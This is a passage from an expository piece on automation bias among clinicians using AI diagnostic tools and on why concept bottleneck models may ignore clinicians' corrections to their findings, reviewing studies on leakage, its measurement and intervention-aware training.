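To detect automation bias, researchers need to know the radiologist's judgment before she saw the model's output, the output itself, her final decision, and the correct answer. Agreement alone is not evidence of bias, because a radiologist who always agrees with a model that is always right has made no mistake. The strictest measure counts only the cases in which she was right, the model was wrong, and she switched to a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) calls this a negative consultation. In a positive consultation, the advice leads her from a wrong answer to a right one.

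Published rates of automation bias can differ enormously depending on what researchers divide by:

overall rate = right answers lost to wrong advice / all judgements made with AI

rate when at risk = right answers lost to wrong advice / judgements where the clinician was right and the AI wrong

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started out right and the system was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of those 48 decisions, which is 35% of them and 2% of all decisions.

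A low overall rate of clinicians adopting AI errors may only mean that the AI was seldom wrong. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the AI's error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so this happened in 10% of the observations where it was wrong. For editable findings, the 10% rate is more useful because it describes what clinicians do when there is something to correct.

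### Estimating the share of tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues tested an intermediate finding, the percentage of cells in a tumour sample that are tumour cells. A pathologist estimates this percentage before a laboratory analyses the tumour's DNA, because the result may be unreliable if it is too low. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%.

The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate this percentage in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 were negative consultations, an automation bias rate of 7%. This rate covers all 560 estimates, so the rate among only those at risk must be higher.

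Only 29 consultations were positive, so these switches removed more right answers than they added. Yet the experts' average error fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. An estimate can move closer to the truth but end up on the wrong side of a threshold, or move further away without crossing it. A tool that improves findings on average can therefore worsen some of the decisions that depend on them.

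Some of the 38 switches may have had little to do with AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour cell percentages, and an expert who estimated 27% in the first round might have said 23% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without advice, so there is no way to tell how often this happened.

For half the images, the experts had to answer within ten seconds, close to the roughly nine seconds per measurement that sonographers in the Tokyo heart-ultrasound trial would have had on AI days. There were 19 negative consultations with the time limit and 19 without it. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but the errors varied so widely that, with so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

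There is firmer evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI in general. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate:

weight on advice = |final − initial| / (|final − initial| + |final − AI's estimate|)

Suppose an expert first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 10%, and the expert settles on 20%. The weight is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5, and the expert's estimate has crossed the 25% threshold. Across all images, the average weight rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. Whether relying more on the AI helps or does harm depends on how good its estimate is.

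### When clinician and model make the same mistake

The strict measure of automation bias leaves out cases where the clinician was wrong from the start. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what one already believes, in a companion paper using the same kind of experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. Experts tended to follow the AI's estimate more closely when it resembled their own wrong estimate, and they became more confident when the AI agreed with them. Time pressure increased their reliance on the AI overall but seemed to weaken this effect.

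The companion paper also describes an earlier study in which physicians judged the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong judgement, almost none of the physicians changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study.

Letting clinicians edit a model's findings offers little protection against mistakes they share with the model. If a radiologist and a model both mistake a jagged margin for a smooth one, the radiologist has no reason to open the list of findings. Shared mistakes may be common, since a model trained on radiologists' labels could learn to misread the same lesions they do.

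Clinicians miss errors even when they are asked to check findings. The companion paper cites an experiment in which researchers planted false labels among AI labels of dividing cells, the same kind of evidence that pathologists checked in xPath. Experts who reviewed the labels failed to reject a significant number of the false ones.

### Radiologists who rejected fewer alerts

Experiments last an hour or two, but clinicians may use the same product for years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied records of 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in one hospital system. Between 2019 and 2022, the system introduced an AI product at its sites to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the product detects one, it displays an orange alert and a preview image with the suspicious area highlighted. Radiologists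 cannot edit this output, but they can reach a different conclusion in their reports.

Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected about 30% of its positive results in the first year after the product arrived, and about 12% by the second year.

This fall could mean that the radiologists learned to trust an accurate tool or that they stopped checking it. In an invented example where the AI flags 100 scans each year, a fall from 30% to 12% means that radiologists reject 12 flags instead of 30. If 88 of the flagged patients have a clot, the original 30 rejections included at least 18 real clots, and rejecting fewer flags can be a large improvement. If only 70 have a clot, the original 30 rejections may all have been right. Radiologists who later reject only 12 accept at least 18 false alarms, and some of those patients will probably take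 blood thinners they don't need.

The hospital records don't show which of these happened, because nobody independently established which flags were right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that fear of liability may have encouraged radiologists to go along with the AI. The flags themselves may also have changed. The AI flagged about 10.7% of scans, so accepting 18 more of every 100 flags should have added about two diagnoses per 100 scans. The researchers saw no clear change in the diagnosis rate, which would fit with the AI producing fewer false alarms. But the monthly rate ranged from 7% to 14%, enough to hide a rise of two points.

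Follow-up scans give limited evidence of whether radiologists were right to reject the AI's findings. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had AI assistance, 1,375 had another within 30 days. Judging by the published percentages, radiologists had rejected a positive AI result in about 26 of these patients. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in about eight of the 26, and neither found one in about 17. In the eight with a clot, the radiologist may have missed it on the first scan, or it may have formed later.

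The follow-up scans are no better at showing whether radiologists were right to diagnose clots that the AI had not detected. In 54% of these cases with a second scan, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on that scan. The first diagnosis may still have been right, because a clot can shrink or disappear between scans. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of the follow-up scans. Patients who need a second scan within a month are also unlikely to be typical. The results are not broken down by year, so they don't show whether radiologists became better at choosing which flags to reject.

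The records also show that the typical radiologist hovered over the preview image for only about a third of the alerts, although she could have examined the same area in the scan itself. The table groups radiologists by how often they hovered.

| Average share of alerts hovered over | Agreement with positive AI results |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who seldom hovered were ignoring the AI, while those who hovered most were checking it and finding reasons to disagree. If so, of two radiologists with the same rejection rate, one may be checking the AI while the other ignores it. To know whether clinicians are checking findings, a hospital would have to record what they look at as well as what they change.

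The number of patient deaths stayed roughly the same after the product was introduced. This is some evidence that it didn't cause serious harm, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists were catching the AI's errors.

### How much wrong advice costs

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, measured both the benefit and the harm of advice. Five junior specialists in endocrinology diagnosed 82 difficult cases alone and then again after seeing the output of PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature. The researchers calculated two rates for each doctor:

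correction rate = wrong diagnoses put right / all diagnoses that were wrong at first

misleading rate = right diagnoses made wrong / all diagnoses that were right at first

The correction rates ranged from 35% to 47%, and every doctor's correction rate was higher than their misleading rate. But the two rates have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other does not give the net gain. Junior specialists working alone were right in about 35% of the 82 cases, or 28. A doctor who corrected 40% of the other 54 would gain about 22 right diagnoses. Even if wrong advice led the doctor to change half of the 28 right diagnoses to wrong ones, the net gain would still be about eight.

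The misleading rate also understates how persuasive wrong advice is, because its denominator includes cases in which PULSE was right as well and so could not mislead the doctor. The rate therefore can't be compared with the 35% calculated from Chanda and colleagues' results.

With PULSE's help, the five doctors were right in 48% to 56% of the cases, while PULSE alone was right in 57%. Each doctor must therefore have rejected right answers from PULSE more often than they corrected wrong ones. For these doctors on these cases, automation neglect reduced accuracy at least as much as automation bias did.

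An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that wrong advice can do far more damage. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, which summarise how suspicious an image looks. They believed the suggested categories came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

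| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps combine two effects. A radiologist who receives a wrong suggestion is exposed to an error and also goes without the help a right suggestion would have given her. Separating the two effects requires knowing how she would have done with no suggestion. The missing help is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, unless the inexperienced radiologists would have been right only about a fifth of the time on their own.

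The same problem affects a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations.

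The trial had no group without AI. If unaided physicians would also have scored about 73%, the planted errors may have done little harm beyond taking away useful help. Still, the physicians knew that AI makes mistakes and were free to ignore it, and they did not recognise the bad advice well enough to match the group whose advice had no planted errors.

### Does showing the findings help?

Supporters of editable findings expect a list of findings to make the model's errors easier to catch, because the radiologist can compare each one with the image. But a plausible list might also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation researchers have tested changes how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

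Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ran one of the larger randomised experiments on this question. They divided 101 radiologists into four groups and gave each one 20 cases with images. One group had no AI. The other three received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or its step-by-step reasoning. The last column of the table shows how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI when its explanation was also wrong.

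| What radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | Matched the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the AI's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. The last column doesn't support that, because radiologists matched a wrong diagnosis just as often with the reasoning as without it. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from the AI's own accuracy, which was 80% when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. When the researchers compared only cases where all the versions were right or all were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. That comparison left out some of the cases in which AI made the most difference.

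Only four or five of the 20 cases in these two groups had wrong diagnoses, and they were not necessarily the same cases. The radiologists also gave no diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so when they matched a wrong one, they might have made the same mistake alone.

The skin-disease experiment by Xu and colleagues is only weak evidence that physicians notice wrong AI advice, though its result seems more encouraging. Wrong advice barely changed the accuracy of the 153 primary care physicians, whichever explanation came with it, and MIT News reported this as clinicians catching the AI's errors. But according to the preprint, physicians working alone put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, and each physician saw about 2.5 cases with wrong advice. If those cases were of average difficulty, wrong advice could have overturned only about one right answer for every three or four physicians,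 so their accuracy could hardly have fallen much even if they noticed none of the errors.

The physicians improved most when they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and least when they also saw a written explanation, although the difference between the two was not significant. The explanations did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

Xu and colleagues also suggest that when an explanation mentions an "irregular border", a person may look again at an ambiguous edge and begin to see it as irregular. In their example, the AI had classified a harmless mole as melanoma, and the written explanation described asymmetry typical of melanoma. The effect was strongest among lay people, but a radiologist looking at a borderline margin might be influenced in the same way.

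A language model wrote those explanations to justify a diagnosis that had already been made, whereas a concept bottleneck model calculates its diagnosis from its findings. Its findings will therefore also tend to fit its diagnosis, even when the diagnosis is wrong. To spot an error, a radiologist has to compare the findings with the image rather than rely on a mismatch between the findings and the diagnosis.

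References to medical literature can be persuasive in the same way. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, each physician judged whether the sources cited by the AI system supported its answer, then decided whether to change their own. The table shows what the physicians did when they disagreed with the system.

| | Thought a source supported the AI | Thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
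| AI right, physician wrong at first: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The system still helped overall, raising the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The results don't prove that the sources caused physicians to give up right answers, because the researchers did not randomly assign which answers seemed well supported. Physicians whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously. But if believable evidence does sway physicians, they will find it harder to reject a wrong diagnosis that comes with believable findings than a wrong diagnosis alone.

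An earlier experiment led by Chanda came closer to testing a list of findings. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), 116 clinicians diagnosed 15 skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles in three rounds. They worked first without AI, then with its diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and the findings it had detected, which it also marked on the image. Xu and colleagues report that Chanda's work found no significant difference in diagnostic performance between types of explanation. The round with findings always came last, so practice should, if anything, have made the findings look more useful than they were. However, the clinicians could not edit the findings, and correcting them might require a closer look than reading them does.

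Another randomised experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from deliberately biased AI advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

Hiding the AI's output until clinicians have made their own judgement may help, but the evidence is mixed. When Xu and colleagues showed physicians the AI's suggestion first, more of them deferred to it completely. The increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points. The order made no difference to physicians' accuracy by the end of the second round. In Huang and colleagues' study, specialists who saw PULSE's output only after making their own diagnosis ended up agreeing with it more than specialists who had it from the start. The groups were made up of different doctors, five in one and three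 in the other, so the difference may reflect the individuals rather than the order.

### Is the clinician's correction right?

A clinician who disagrees with a finding has not necessarily found an error. In the breast-ultrasound study by Bunnell and colleagues, the two radiologists' agreement scores were 0.73 for the margin and 0.31 for the features behind the lesion. A simple formula turns these figures into something easier to picture:

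share of cases in which readers agree = c + k × (1 − c)

Here k is the agreement score and c is the share of cases in which the readers would agree by chance. If each radiologist classified half the lesions as suspicious, c would be 0.5, and they would agree on about 87% of margins and 66% of the features behind the lesion. If a model copied the first radiologist's labels perfectly, the second radiologist would still want to change about 13% of the margin labels and about 34% of the labels for features behind the lesion. All these changes would be mistakes by the first radiologist's standard.

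Dermatologists also disagree about whether a description fits an image. In the study by Xu and colleagues, three dermatologists rated how accurate the AI's explanations were, and their agreement was 0.42 on a similar scale. Correcting a finding takes much the same judgement, so one dermatologist might often correct a finding that another would have left alone.

Clinicians can also be wrong when they correct a measurement. When the pathology experts worked alone without a time limit, their estimates of the percentage of tumour cells were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points. If one of them changed an AI estimate from 20% to 35%, the sample would move above the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing, but the new figure could easily be less accurate than the AI's estimate.

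One response is to let clinicians say how sure they are. In the invented breast-ultrasound model, setting the irregular margin to 1 gave a probability of cancer of 0.85. If she is only 70% sure that the margin is irregular, the software could enter 0.7, which gives a probability of 0.73. Alternatively, it could calculate the probability of cancer for each possible margin and average the results:

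0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.32 ≈ 0.69

The two methods give different answers because the diagnosis step's output probability is not a linear function of the findings. The gap is small here but could be larger in a model with a more complicated diagnosis step. With averaging, the diagnosis step receives only a 0 or a 1 for the corrected finding, which suits a model trained on yes/no annotations.

Uncertainty about corrections also affects the choice between sliders and switches. Experienced readers often disagree about the features behind a breast lesion, so a halfway value may describe the evidence better than a yes or a no, though it may mean little for a feature like a bird's striped chest.

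This only works if clinicians can judge their own certainty. When a radiologist says she is 70% sure, she should be right about 70% of the time. Among the primary care physicians in the skin-disease experiment, the correlation between confidence and accuracy without AI was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They were diagnosing whole diseases, and most of them found the task very hard. A radiologist judging a familiar feature may be better at judging her own certainty. A hospital could check by comparing her confidence in past corrections with how often the readings of several colleagues agreed with them.

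## Why a model can ignore a correction

A radiologist can correct the model's finding about the margin, yet the probability of cancer may hardly change. Something similar may have happened in the dermatology experiment by Furby and colleagues, where only 14 of the doctors' 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. Whether a correction changes the diagnosis depends on how much the diagnosis step learned to rely on that finding during training.

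In the invented breast-ultrasound model, the margin had a weight of 2.5, and correcting it from 0.1 to 1 raised the probability of cancer from 0.38 to 0.85. Suppose the developers build another version, in which the diagnosis step receives the margin and also a score that a neural network computes directly from the image:

log-odds = −2 + 0.3 × irregular margin + image score

For this lesion, the image score is 0.97.

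| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Irregular margin (weight 0.3) | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Image score | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Log-odds | −1.00 | −0.73 |
| Probability of malignancy | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The radiologist has made the same correction as before, but it multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.3 instead of 9.5. During training, the network behind the image score received the pixels at the lesion's edge, so the margin entry added little to the model's accuracy and was given a small weight. Correcting the entry doesn't change the image score, which may still reflect the same misreading of the edge.

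### Where a correction gets lost

If shadowing is weak evidence of cancer, its weight should be small, and correcting it should change little. But sequential training can also give a small weight to strong evidence if the encoder often gets that finding wrong. Clinicians will then often need to correct the finding, but their corrections will have little effect on the diagnosis.

Other findings can also carry the same information. If lesions with a jagged margin usually have an irregular shape too, a model could split the weight of 2.5 equally between the two. Suppose the encoder gives both a value of 0.1. The starting probability is still 0.38, but correcting the margin alone raises it only to 0.65. For the full effect, the radiologist would also have to change the shape, and she has no reason to do that if the shape looks regular to her.

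Leakage is harder to spot because it involves small numerical differences in the findings. Suppose the encoder gives a smooth margin a value of 0.10 when the rest of the image looks harmless and 0.14 when it looks suspicious. A radiologist would read both as "smooth", but the diagnosis step can learn to treat 0.14 as a sign of cancer. Joint training encourages this because it adjusts the encoder to reduce errors in both the diagnosis and the findings. If every finding's value carries a little information about how suspicious the whole image looks, correcting one finding leaves that information in all the others.

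A model may also have a side channel, a direct path from the image to the diagnosis that bypasses the findings. Koh and colleagues suggested in 2020 that this path could make up for an incomplete list of findings, but warned that it might also account for the finding a clinician is trying to correct. That may be why corrections did not improve Bunnell and colleagues' breast-ultrasound model when it had a side channel.

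Some designs include a side channel under another name. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wang, Hou and Chen, 2024) adds "unknown concepts" to the named findings in models for skin, breast and lung images. The model learns scores for these concepts without labels and uses them alongside the named findings to make a diagnosis. A clinician can't correct these scores because nobody knows what they stand for.

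Some models store each finding as a vector, a list of numbers, instead of a single value. In one such design, ProbCBM, a correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". *Measuring What Matters* reports that these two learned vectors were nearly identical for a finding the model could not recognise in images, so the diagnosis step received almost the same input whichever one a clinician chose.

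### How researchers found the problem

The first sign that a model can ignore a correction came from a control model built by Koh and colleagues. They trained it jointly with λ at 0.01, so errors in the findings counted for very little. When they replaced the findings on knee x-rays with the reference values, their other knee models became more accurate, but the control's error rose slightly.

The control could have been a special case because its λ was so small. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, therefore tested joint training with λ at 1, the value Koh and colleagues had chosen for their main knee model. They trained ten separate models, each limited to a different one of the ten findings. If a model's only information about a knee is one finding, it should do no better than a model given the true value of that finding. The table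 shows the typical error in the arthritis grade, which runs from 0 to 3.

| Training method | One finding (range across the ten) | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True findings supplied | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model was almost as accurate with one finding as with all ten. It must have encoded other information about the grade in that single value, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that "there is no concept bottleneck". They thought sequential training avoided the problem because its errors were similar to those made using the true finding. But its errors were lower for nine of the ten findings and the same for the tenth, which suggests that some information leaked in sequential training too.

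Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that models trained sequentially still leak extra information through their findings. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained an encoder to predict whether each remaining digit was a four and whether it was a five. The true answer was always no, so the two findings should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the encoder's two probabilities was right 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The probabilities carried information about each digit's appearance because they varied with how much it looked like a four or a five. The encoder had finished training before the second network started to learn odd from even, so it had not been trained to encode the answer.

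Another of their experiments left a finding off the list. The right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the list covered only two of the numbers. When exactly one of those two is positive, the third decides the answer, so a model given only the true values of the two findings cannot determine it. Such a model had an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained concept bottleneck model with the same two findings reached 0.999, because the values it produced for them also carried information about the third number. Adding an unnamed slot for the missing finding did not reliably keep that information out of the named slots.

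Rounding the values to 0 or 1 only partly solves the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no features could capture more about simple images than one might expect.

The training data may be part of the cause. Margeloiu and colleagues found that their bird models used the whole bird in a photograph, not just the wing, to predict the wing's pattern. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that models can learn to use the right part of the image if the findings don't always occur together. For breast ultrasound, that would mean training on enough lesions with a jagged margin but a regular shape, and the reverse.

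*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes the strongest version of the criticism. Ordinary training makes each stored value predict its finding, but does nothing to keep other information out of that value. The paper proposes a minimal concept bottleneck model, which also requires the finding to predict the stored value. An encoder that gave two equally smooth margins different values, such as 0.10 and 0.14, would violate this requirement.

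### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what the predicted findings reveal about the diagnosis to someone who already knows the true findings:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the diagnosis, c the true findings and ĉ the predicted ones. H(y | c) is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains about the diagnosis once c is known.

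Leakage can be estimated with two classifiers, one trained to predict the diagnosis from the true findings and the other from the true and predicted findings together. For each classifier, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right diagnosis in each test case, then average over the cases. Leakage is the first classifier's average minus the second's. For example, if the first always gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.6 and the second always gives it 0.8, the averages are 0.51 and 0.22, so the leakage is 0.29. It would be zero if the predicted findings added nothing.

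Makonnen and colleagues tested the method mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage. The estimates usually fell when the researchers reduced the leakage, but a few were negative, although true leakage cannot be. Yes/no medical labels add a difficulty because they are coarse. An encoder might reasonably give a slightly jagged margin 0.6 and a spiky one 0.95. If spiky margins are more often malignant, the formula counts that difference as leakage, although a radiologist would say it is part of what the finding means.

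In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measure leakage without estimating entropy. They rank the findings by how strongly the true values correlate with the diagnosis, then add them one at a time, weakest first, to two classifiers, one using the true values and the other the predicted values. Findings that are nearly irrelevant to the diagnosis should be of little use to either classifier, so if the one using predicted values performs better, that suggests leakage. The score is its average lead, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

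Neither score shows whether a correction will work. Margeloiu and colleagues found heavy leakage under joint training with λ at 1. Koh and colleagues trained their joint knee model with the same λ, yet correcting its findings made it more accurate.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the fault

Developers usually report how accurately a model predicts the findings and the diagnosis, but a model can do well on both and still ignore corrections. Debole and colleagues point out that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect performance.

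An experiment in *Measuring What Matters* shows how an accuracy check can even favour the wrong model. The researchers generated pictures of fictional robots and wrote the rule that sorts them into two types by their body parts, so they knew how much each finding should count. One finding was whether the robot had knees, which the encoder could only guess. They trained a version in which the weight on knees could not be negative. Developers of medical models sometimes impose such constraints to match clinical expectations. The true weight was negative, so the constraint set the model's weight to zero.

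In training, the constrained version was 91.5% accurate and the unconstrained one 93.0%, a loss that many developers would accept. On new robots, the constrained version was more accurate before any corrections, because it no longer relied on a guess. But correcting every finding improved it by only 1 or 2 percentage points, while the unconstrained version gained about 8 and ended up more accurate. A developer who compared them on new robots without corrections would therefore have chosen the version that ignored the most useful correction.

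The same researchers checked for leakage by rounding a model's own predicted findings to 0 or 1 and entering them as if they were corrections. Rounding does not change any finding from present to absent or the reverse, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the diagnosis step was using the decimals. For models whose findings an AI system had chosen or labelled, accuracy fell about as much as when the researchers entered the true values. Rounding also discards the encoder's genuine uncertainty, so a small drop would not prove leakage.

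The most direct test is to correct findings in new cases and see how much the diagnosis improves. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this intervenability:

intervenability = average of (error before correction − error after correction)

One way to measure the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct diagnosis. If the invented lesion is malignant, correcting the model's finding about its margin reduces this error by about 0.8 in the original model but by only about 0.2 in the version with the side channel.

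### Deleting findings is a different test

Some medical papers report an "intervention" test that deletes findings instead of correcting them. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that grades placenta accreta spectrum, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, from ultrasound scans. Yang, Xiao and colleagues set a finding to zero if its score was above a threshold. The lowest threshold deleted the most findings, and the AUC for the diagnosis fell from 86.7% to 70.2%. They conclude that the model relies strongly on its findings. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on four datasets, and the AUC fell as low as 50%. They present this as evidence that the model's explanations are faithful.

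Deleting values from the list of findings shows that the diagnosis depends on those numbers, but it can't show that the diagnosis depends on what the findings mean, because deleting a value also removes any other information about the scan encoded in it. A model that stored its overall impression of the scan in the values' decimal places would also lose accuracy when they were deleted.

Deletion also removes findings that the model had right, whereas a clinician changes those she thinks are wrong and sometimes adds one that the model missed. The placenta study shows only one real correction, in which changing the entry for skin thickening moved a diagnosis from benign to malignant, and one success is not enough to estimate how often corrections would work.

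### The case for allowing leakage

Most researchers in this field treat leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that useful models often need some of it, because real lists of findings are seldom complete. When the list is incomplete, the image X still holds information about the diagnosis Y after the findings C are known (I(Y; X | C) > 0), and a strict bottleneck discards that information.

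The robot benchmark shows that a missing finding can make a model less accurate even after correction. In one experiment, the list named six types of foot, but 40% of the test robots had a type that was not on it, so no correction could supply it. After the researchers had corrected every listed finding, an ordinary concept bottleneck model was right on 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest.

Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to identify 200 species of bird from only 22 findings instead of the usual 112. Before any corrections, a strict model with independent training was right 47.6% of the time, and a leaky model, whose final step also received 500 unnamed values from the image, was right 73.3% of the time. The two predicted the findings almost equally well. Large side channels like this one had made models almost unresponsive to corrections under ordinary joint training. But the leaky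 model had also been trained on corrected findings, and it did respond. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the strict model was with every finding corrected.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the extra information makes up for what the list of findings lacks, and if all the information about each listed finding is in the part of the model that a correction replaces. The invented side-channel model fails the second condition because its image score contains a separate reading of the margin that the radiologist can't correct.

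These results refute the claim that leakage always blocks corrections. They are weaker evidence about clinics, because the corrections were simulated and the birds' reference findings are unusually informative, as they were in the sparrow experiment. Espinosa Zarlenga reports similar trends on other tasks, but also accepts that leakage may make corrections less effective when new images differ from the training images. Images could differ in this way after a hospital buys a different scanner.

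*Measuring What Matters* reports less encouraging results for leaky models. Three leaky designs could in principle have inferred the missing type of foot from the image, but even with perfect corrections, none did better than an ordinary image classifier. One of them had encoded the shape of the unfamiliar feet almost perfectly, but in a form that its final step had not learned to use.

If a leaky model's diagnosis is still wrong after a clinician has checked all the named findings, she can only overrule it, because she can't correct the unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with the same incomplete list of findings can't fully explain its answers either, and is less accurate.

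### Training a model to use corrections

Independent training is the simplest remedy, because the diagnosis step never learns to use the decimal values the encoder outputs. Margeloiu and colleagues thought it might be the only one of the three training methods that works as intended. But it can make the model less accurate, even with a long list of findings. When Koh and colleagues identified birds from 112 findings, the independent model misidentified 24.0% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the joint model and 17.5% for an ordinary classifier.

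Koh and colleagues also tried a compromise, a joint model that passed probabilities instead of logits to its final step. Corrections worked better, but the error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

Intervention-aware training gives the model practice with corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga's version adds a third term to the sum that joint training minimises:

error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the findings + μ × error in the diagnosis after correcting every finding

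When μ is zero, this is ordinary joint training. As μ grows, the diagnosis step has to work well with true findings, much as in independent training, but it can still use other information from the image. In one design, the extra term lengthened training by only about 10%. Other developers get a similar effect by correcting a random selection of findings during training.

Strongly weighting this term made several leaky designs respond to corrections they had ignored. It even worked on an ordinary classifier that had never learned to predict the findings. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned each finding to one of the classifier's internal values and overwrote those values with the true findings during training. The classifier's accuracy improved when it received the same kind of correction at test time. The method still needs training images with annotated findings. It also prepares the model for complete,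 accurate corrections, but a busy clinician may change only one finding and get it wrong.

A hospital may already have an accurate classifier with no findings to edit. Laguna and colleagues devised a way to make one editable. They train a small model, called a probe, to predict the findings from the classifier's internal values. When a clinician changes a finding, the software searches for new internal values that minimise this sum:

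λ × mismatch between the probe's findings and the clinician's + distance from the original internal values

The rest of the classifier then runs on the new values. If the classifier doesn't rely on the findings, correcting them may have little effect, so the researchers also fine-tune it on a small annotated set to reduce its error after corrections.

They tested the method on chest x-rays, where the model had to decide whether a scan was abnormal and the findings were specific abnormalities. Corrections did not help the original classifier. They did help after fine-tuning, and the corrected classifier outperformed a concept bottleneck model. The fine-tuned classifier was also more accurate without corrections, with an AUC of 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original classifier and 0.765 for the concept bottleneck model. Another approach converted the already trained classifier into a concept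 bottleneck model, but corrections then helped slightly, did nothing or made the answer worse.

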